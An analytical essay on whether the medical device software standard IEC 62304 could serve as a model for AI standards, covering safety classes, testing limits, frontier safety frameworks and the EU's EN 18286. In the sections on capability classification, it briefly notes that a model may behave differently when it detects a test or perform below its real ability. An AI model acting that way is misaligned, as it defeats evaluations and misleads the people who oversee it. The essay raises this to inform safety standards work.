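Some vendors have given manufacturers the wrong publication date for the second edition of IEC 62304. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) announced publication for August 12, 2026, and claimed that the final draft stage had begun on May 22. A later version moved publication to late 2026 or early 2027 but kept the May date. Both versions contradict the IEC's project record. The copy kept by Serbia's standards institute, ISS's *IEC 62304 ED2*, lists the next step as a committee draft, a much earlier stage, due on May 29. The business plan of the IEC committee responsible for the standard (IEC,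 2026) targets publication in 2028. The Johner Institute cites an IEC forecast of October 2028 but thinks 2029 may be more realistic, because it does not expect a final draft before 2028.

The draft replaces the three safety classes with two "process rigor levels". Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and Level II to classes B and C. Under the current wording, which may change, software qualifies for Level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible. Risk controls outside the software still count when assigning the level. Some manufacturers of class B software would face more work, but the Johner Institute reports a discussion about letting manufacturers keep something like the B and C distinction within Level II.

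The rule that software is certain to fail would also change. Manufacturers would assume that the software contains defects, but could argue that a defect might not cause a failure. This could matter for machine learning, because the X-ray team has measured how often its model misses a cancer. The program would not qualify for Level I, since a miss rate of 5% hardly makes a missed cancer "very unlikely" and the harm is not negligible. The team would also have to show that the rate holds for patients unlike those in its test.

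The new edition would cover all health software, including some fitness apps and hospital record systems. The draft scope clause in BSI's *BS EN IEC 62304 Ed2. Medical device software* explicitly includes machine learning but excludes data quality and the validation of "emergent characteristics or functionality" of AI. For the X-ray program, it would exclude whether the training images were suitable and whether the model has learned to detect cancer well enough for patients. A note states that training data has its own life cycle and refers readers to other standards for help.

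Kaestner describes the small role of AI in the new edition as deliberate. The 2025 draft had new requirements for AI planning, but even these may be dropped. IntuitionLabs, citing the German standards organization VDE, reports that the July 2026 working draft puts its AI material in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

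## The case for copying it in AI standards, and the objections

Few people who write about AI rules discuss IEC 62304 in detail, and those who cite it tend to want to copy only one feature. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the most direct comparison. It names the standard twice, and Zuhdi is a consultant on medical software.

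The case for copying IEC 62304 starts with its safety classes, which match safeguards to risk. IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, has four "safety integrity levels" that determine what the developer must do. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that the car industry adapted this principle in ISO 26262 and the medical device industry in IEC 62304. AI standards often don't link safeguards to risk in this way. IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines five measurable tiers of transparency but gives developers little help in deciding which tier suits which risk.

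Pouget and Zuhdi also draw on IEC 62304 when they discuss companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model, such as a large language model. They see a parallel in the standard's rules for SOUP, the ready-made software components in a medical device. They write that manufacturers must "rigorously assess the safety" of these components, and add controls, risk analysis and testing if the supplier's documentation is inadequate. The rules are less strict than this suggests. A company could meet them for a language model by specifying the model's task and reviewing any published defect list, and still learn very little about the model.

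Other comparisons with medical devices mostly concern a different part of the regulatory system. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a report on workshops that two US think tanks held in 2022, includes a case study of how the FDA approves medical devices. A maker can get faster approval by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, but a series of small changes, each harmless on its own, can end in a device quite unlike the one the FDA originally assessed. According to the report, this "predicate creep" will probably be harder to control in AI, because developers modify models constantly and cannot predict the effects well. The warning is useful for any system that approves new products by comparison with old ones, but it does not concern IEC 62304, which requires the manufacturer to analyze every modification.

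Aboy and Minssen's case study for Microsoft, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describes how bench tests, performance standards and clinical studies establish a device's safety before sale. IEC 62304 leaves much of this evidence about the finished product to other standards. In 2024, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a list of case studies for AI standards, none of which covers medical device software.

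None of these publications sets out a full argument for copying the standard, but such an argument would need four premises:

1. Testing alone cannot show that complex software is safe.
2. A disciplined development process reduces dangerous defects.
3. A standard can match the required effort to the harm a failure could cause.
4. Regulators can give a voluntary standard legal weight.

### Testing has limits, but AI has fewer alternatives

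The FDA's reason for distrusting tests, that a program has far more possible paths than anyone can try, applies at least as well to a chatbot that accepts any text. Suppose a developer wants to show that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one in a million conversations. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, the developer needs roughly 3 ÷ p tests to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. To show at that level that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million conversations without a failure.

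Three million test infusions would be impractical for a pump manufacturer, but an AI developer could run that many test conversations because software can write the questions and grade the answers. The harder problem is that the result holds only for conversations like those in the test. Pouget and Zuhdi give the example of Waymo and Cruise, whose self-driving cars still had unacceptable accidents after more than a million miles of evaluation.

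So the premise holds for AI, but it supports a process standard less strongly there than it does for medical devices. Device makers can supplement their tests by reading the code and comparing it with the design. Pouget and Zuhdi compare ordinary software to an engine, whose parts an inspector can check separately, and most machine-learning systems to the human body. They note that the 2010 software part of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems, because developers cannot verify it in as much detail as ordinary software. A trained model has no design to review, so an AI version of IEC 62304 would have to rely on tests more than the original does.

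### Weak evidence that process prevents harm

The case for copying IEC 62304 in AI standards depends mostly on the claim that a disciplined process reduces dangerous defects. The evidence for that claim is indirect, and no published study appears to isolate the standard's effect on recalls or injuries.

Recall statistics since 2006 cannot settle whether the standard works. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues, in *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (2013), examined 5,294 US recalls from 2006 to 2011 and attributed almost 23% to computer-related failures. That is about three times the share that the FDA attributed to software in the 1990s, but it doesn't show that the standard failed, because the 2013 category includes hardware faults and far more devices contained computers than in the 1990s. A fair test would compare faults per device in use between makers that adopted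 the standard and similar makers that did not.

The evidence is better for software in general. Donald Harter, Chris Kemerer and Sandra Slaughter analyzed 7,545 defects from projects at one large software firm in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (2012). Projects with more mature processes were significantly less likely to have severe defects. The benefit was greater for large or complex systems and smaller where the requirements were ambiguous or incomplete. The study covers one firm and a process scheme other than IEC 62304, so it supports the premise for ordinary software but doesn't prove it for medical devices. Given the finding about requirements, mature processes may help less with general-purpose AI, since nobody can write a complete list of what a chatbot should do.

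Even a process that reduces defects doesn't show that a particular product is safe enough to use. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study critical computer systems, write that the classical approach to showing that a system is safe requires a near-complete understanding of how its critical components behave. Records of good practice can contribute to that understanding but can't replace it.

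Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. They would trust the model as little as possible and put simpler systems around it to block dangerous actions. A motor that cannot exceed 2 mL an hour protects a patient from faulty pump software in the same way. They acknowledge that this is often difficult. A guard for a self-driving car, for example, has to recognize other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning too.

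### Matching effort to harm

Grading works well enough in device software, and an AI standard could have grades too, but deciding what to grade is difficult. IEC 62304's classes depend on the risk of physical injury, so a hiring program that unfairly rejected women would probably be class A, which has the lightest duties.

The EU's AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and Pouget and Zuhdi find that existing risk management standards give no meaningful guidance on how serious a violation is or how much risk is acceptable. They suggest that the European Commission set thresholds. For instance, a consistent 20% gap in scores between men and women could trigger an investigation of a system that evaluates workers, while a system that controls access to medical care might need a much lower limit. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are reluctant to set such limits because they feel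 they lack both the expertise and the authority.

Firms may also look for the cheapest grade they can justify. A speaker told Narayanan and colleagues that something similar happens in banking, where an international standard lets large banks choose within a range of debt levels. Banks typically choose the riskiest permitted level, the speaker said, because it is the most profitable. Their report advises standards developers to expect this wherever businesses have a reason to prefer one end of a range. IEC 62304 limits the problem by making class C the default, but the manufacturer still judges which risks are acceptable.

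An easily measured proxy for harm can fail too. The US Department of Defense has often based how thoroughly it tests a system partly on the system's cost, with extra oversight for programs above about $3 billion. Narayanan and colleagues object that a cheap AI system can still do great damage, for example by giving commanders bad advice.

### General-purpose models have no single use to classify

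A manufacturer can classify an infusion pump because it knows what the pump is for, but the same language model might be used to write a birthday message or calculate a drug dose. If developers assumed the worst case, as IEC 62304 requires, every capable model would be class C, and the classes would no longer distinguish models that need a rigorous development process from those that need a lighter one.

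Pouget and Zuhdi count 240 AI-based medical devices approved in Europe between 2015 and March 2020, more than half of them in radiology. No standard covered AI in these devices, but regulators could accept most of them because the uses were narrow and the regulators understood the purpose, the data and the range of possible outputs.

One reply is to classify each finished product and treat the model inside it as a component. A company that uses a language model to calculate doses would then have class C software, and one that uses it for birthday messages would have class A. This preserves the logic of IEC 62304 and makes the company that knows how the model is used responsible. But that company may be unable to inspect or repair the model. Classifying each product in isolation would also miss the serious problem that a single flaw in the model could cause across thousands of products, even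 if each one deserved class A. In 2023, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that a grocery assistant, a business tool and Snapchat's chatbot all ran on GPT-4 and would probably share its flaws.

Another difficulty is that IEC 62304 puts its main checks before release, which makes sense for a pump that cannot hurt a patient until a hospital uses it. An AI model can cause harm before release, because a thief could copy its weights as soon as training ends, or the developer might let it operate the company's own computers while still testing it. European law covers part of this gap. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard for the AI Act, gives internal use of a company's own AI system as an example of putting it into service, the point by which the system must comply. The example does not cover training.

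Unlike pump software, an AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, so a good result before release may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Classifying by capability instead

AI companies can classify models by capability instead of by use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, publish frontier safety frameworks, their policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice substantial help to make a biological weapon, and sets out the security measures and safeguards the company intends to have in place when a model reaches a given capability threshold. As with safety classes, a higher grade brings more duties. This approach also doesn't need a stated purpose, and the company can test for these capabilities during training instead of waiting for release.

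The main weakness is that a company has to measure capability. A pump manufacturer can assign a class before anyone writes code, by assuming that the software will fail and asking who would get hurt. An AI company usually has to test the model, so its grade depends on the kind of evidence that IEC 62304 is designed not to rely on. If the tests are too easy, or the model performs below its real ability, the company will apply too few safeguards. It could borrow IEC 62304's default and treat a new model as dangerous until good evidence shows otherwise. That would be safer but expensive, and someone would still have to decide what counts as good evidence.

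Companies also write their own thresholds and can change them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds some outside structure by calling on providers to set out a Safety and Security Framework that describes who is responsible for managing severe risks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report finds that these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. They are process rules, like those in IEC 62304, but they govern how a company manages risk more than how its engineers build the model.

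### EN 18286 and the weight of law

Device makers take IEC 62304 seriously because the FDA can keep a device off the market. A voluntary AI standard needs a similar power behind it, and in Europe the AI Act provides one for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

The nearest European counterpart to IEC 62304 is EN 18286, a standard for the quality management systems of companies that provide AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, its listing in the Official Journal took effect on October 14 through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated a week later, confirms that EN 18286 was then the only harmonised standard for the Act.

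The comparison below uses the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, so details of the final text may differ.

| Subject | IEC 62304 | EN 18286 (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Medical device software | AI systems in any sector |
| Grading | Classes A, B and C determine the tasks | Development and operation clauses have no such classes; several duties vary with risk |
| Design | Architecture and software units for classes B and C; detailed design for class C | Requirements and specifications that the provider can verify |
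| Validation | Outside its scope | Compulsory, before release and afterward |
| Training data | No dedicated process | Procedures for collecting, labeling, storing and retiring data |
| Outside suppliers | Requirements for SOUP and review of published defect lists | Criteria for choosing suppliers, regular re-evaluation and verification records |
| Changes | Analysis of each modification | Review of planned and unintended changes, with an option to document some in advance |
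| Serious incidents | No reporting deadlines | Report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other cases |

EN 18286 fills several of the gaps that machine learning exposes in IEC 62304. Its option for documenting changes in advance resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans and can cover models that continue to learn after release. Like IEC 62304, it is a process standard, so the provider must set numerical limits or other measurable criteria for its tests, but the draft does not set a required accuracy for a hiring program, for example.

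In other ways the draft is closer to ISO 13485, the quality management standard for device makers, than to IEC 62304. It requires a company to have procedures for design and testing, but doesn't require engineers to divide software into units or test how the parts work together. It recommends that device makers with an ISO 13485 system add the new requirements to their existing processes. It also assumes that the provider can state an intended purpose, so it doesn't solve the classification problem for general-purpose models.

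EN 18286 now has a stronger legal effect in Europe than IEC 62304. It gained harmonised status about three months after adoption, while EN 62304 still lacks that status under the Medical Device Regulation. Products developed under EN 18286 are therefore presumed to conform, mainly to Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. Separate standards for risk management, data quality and accuracy were still in development in October 2026.

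The presumption will matter more once the high-risk rules apply, from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Lawmakers postponed the rules to those dates partly because the standards were late, according to the European Parliament briefing. CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Giving a standard legal weight can therefore delay the law when the standard is late.

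It also gives those people influence over what the law means in practice. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Two civil society groups that Pouget and Zuhdi quote, ANEC and European Digital Rights, go further and argue that decisions with severe effects on people's rights should stay within the democratic process. The objection is weaker for rules on version control than for decisions about how much discrimination is acceptable.

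As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to the Code of Practice, which it describes as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. But following the Code does not give a developer a presumption of conformity.
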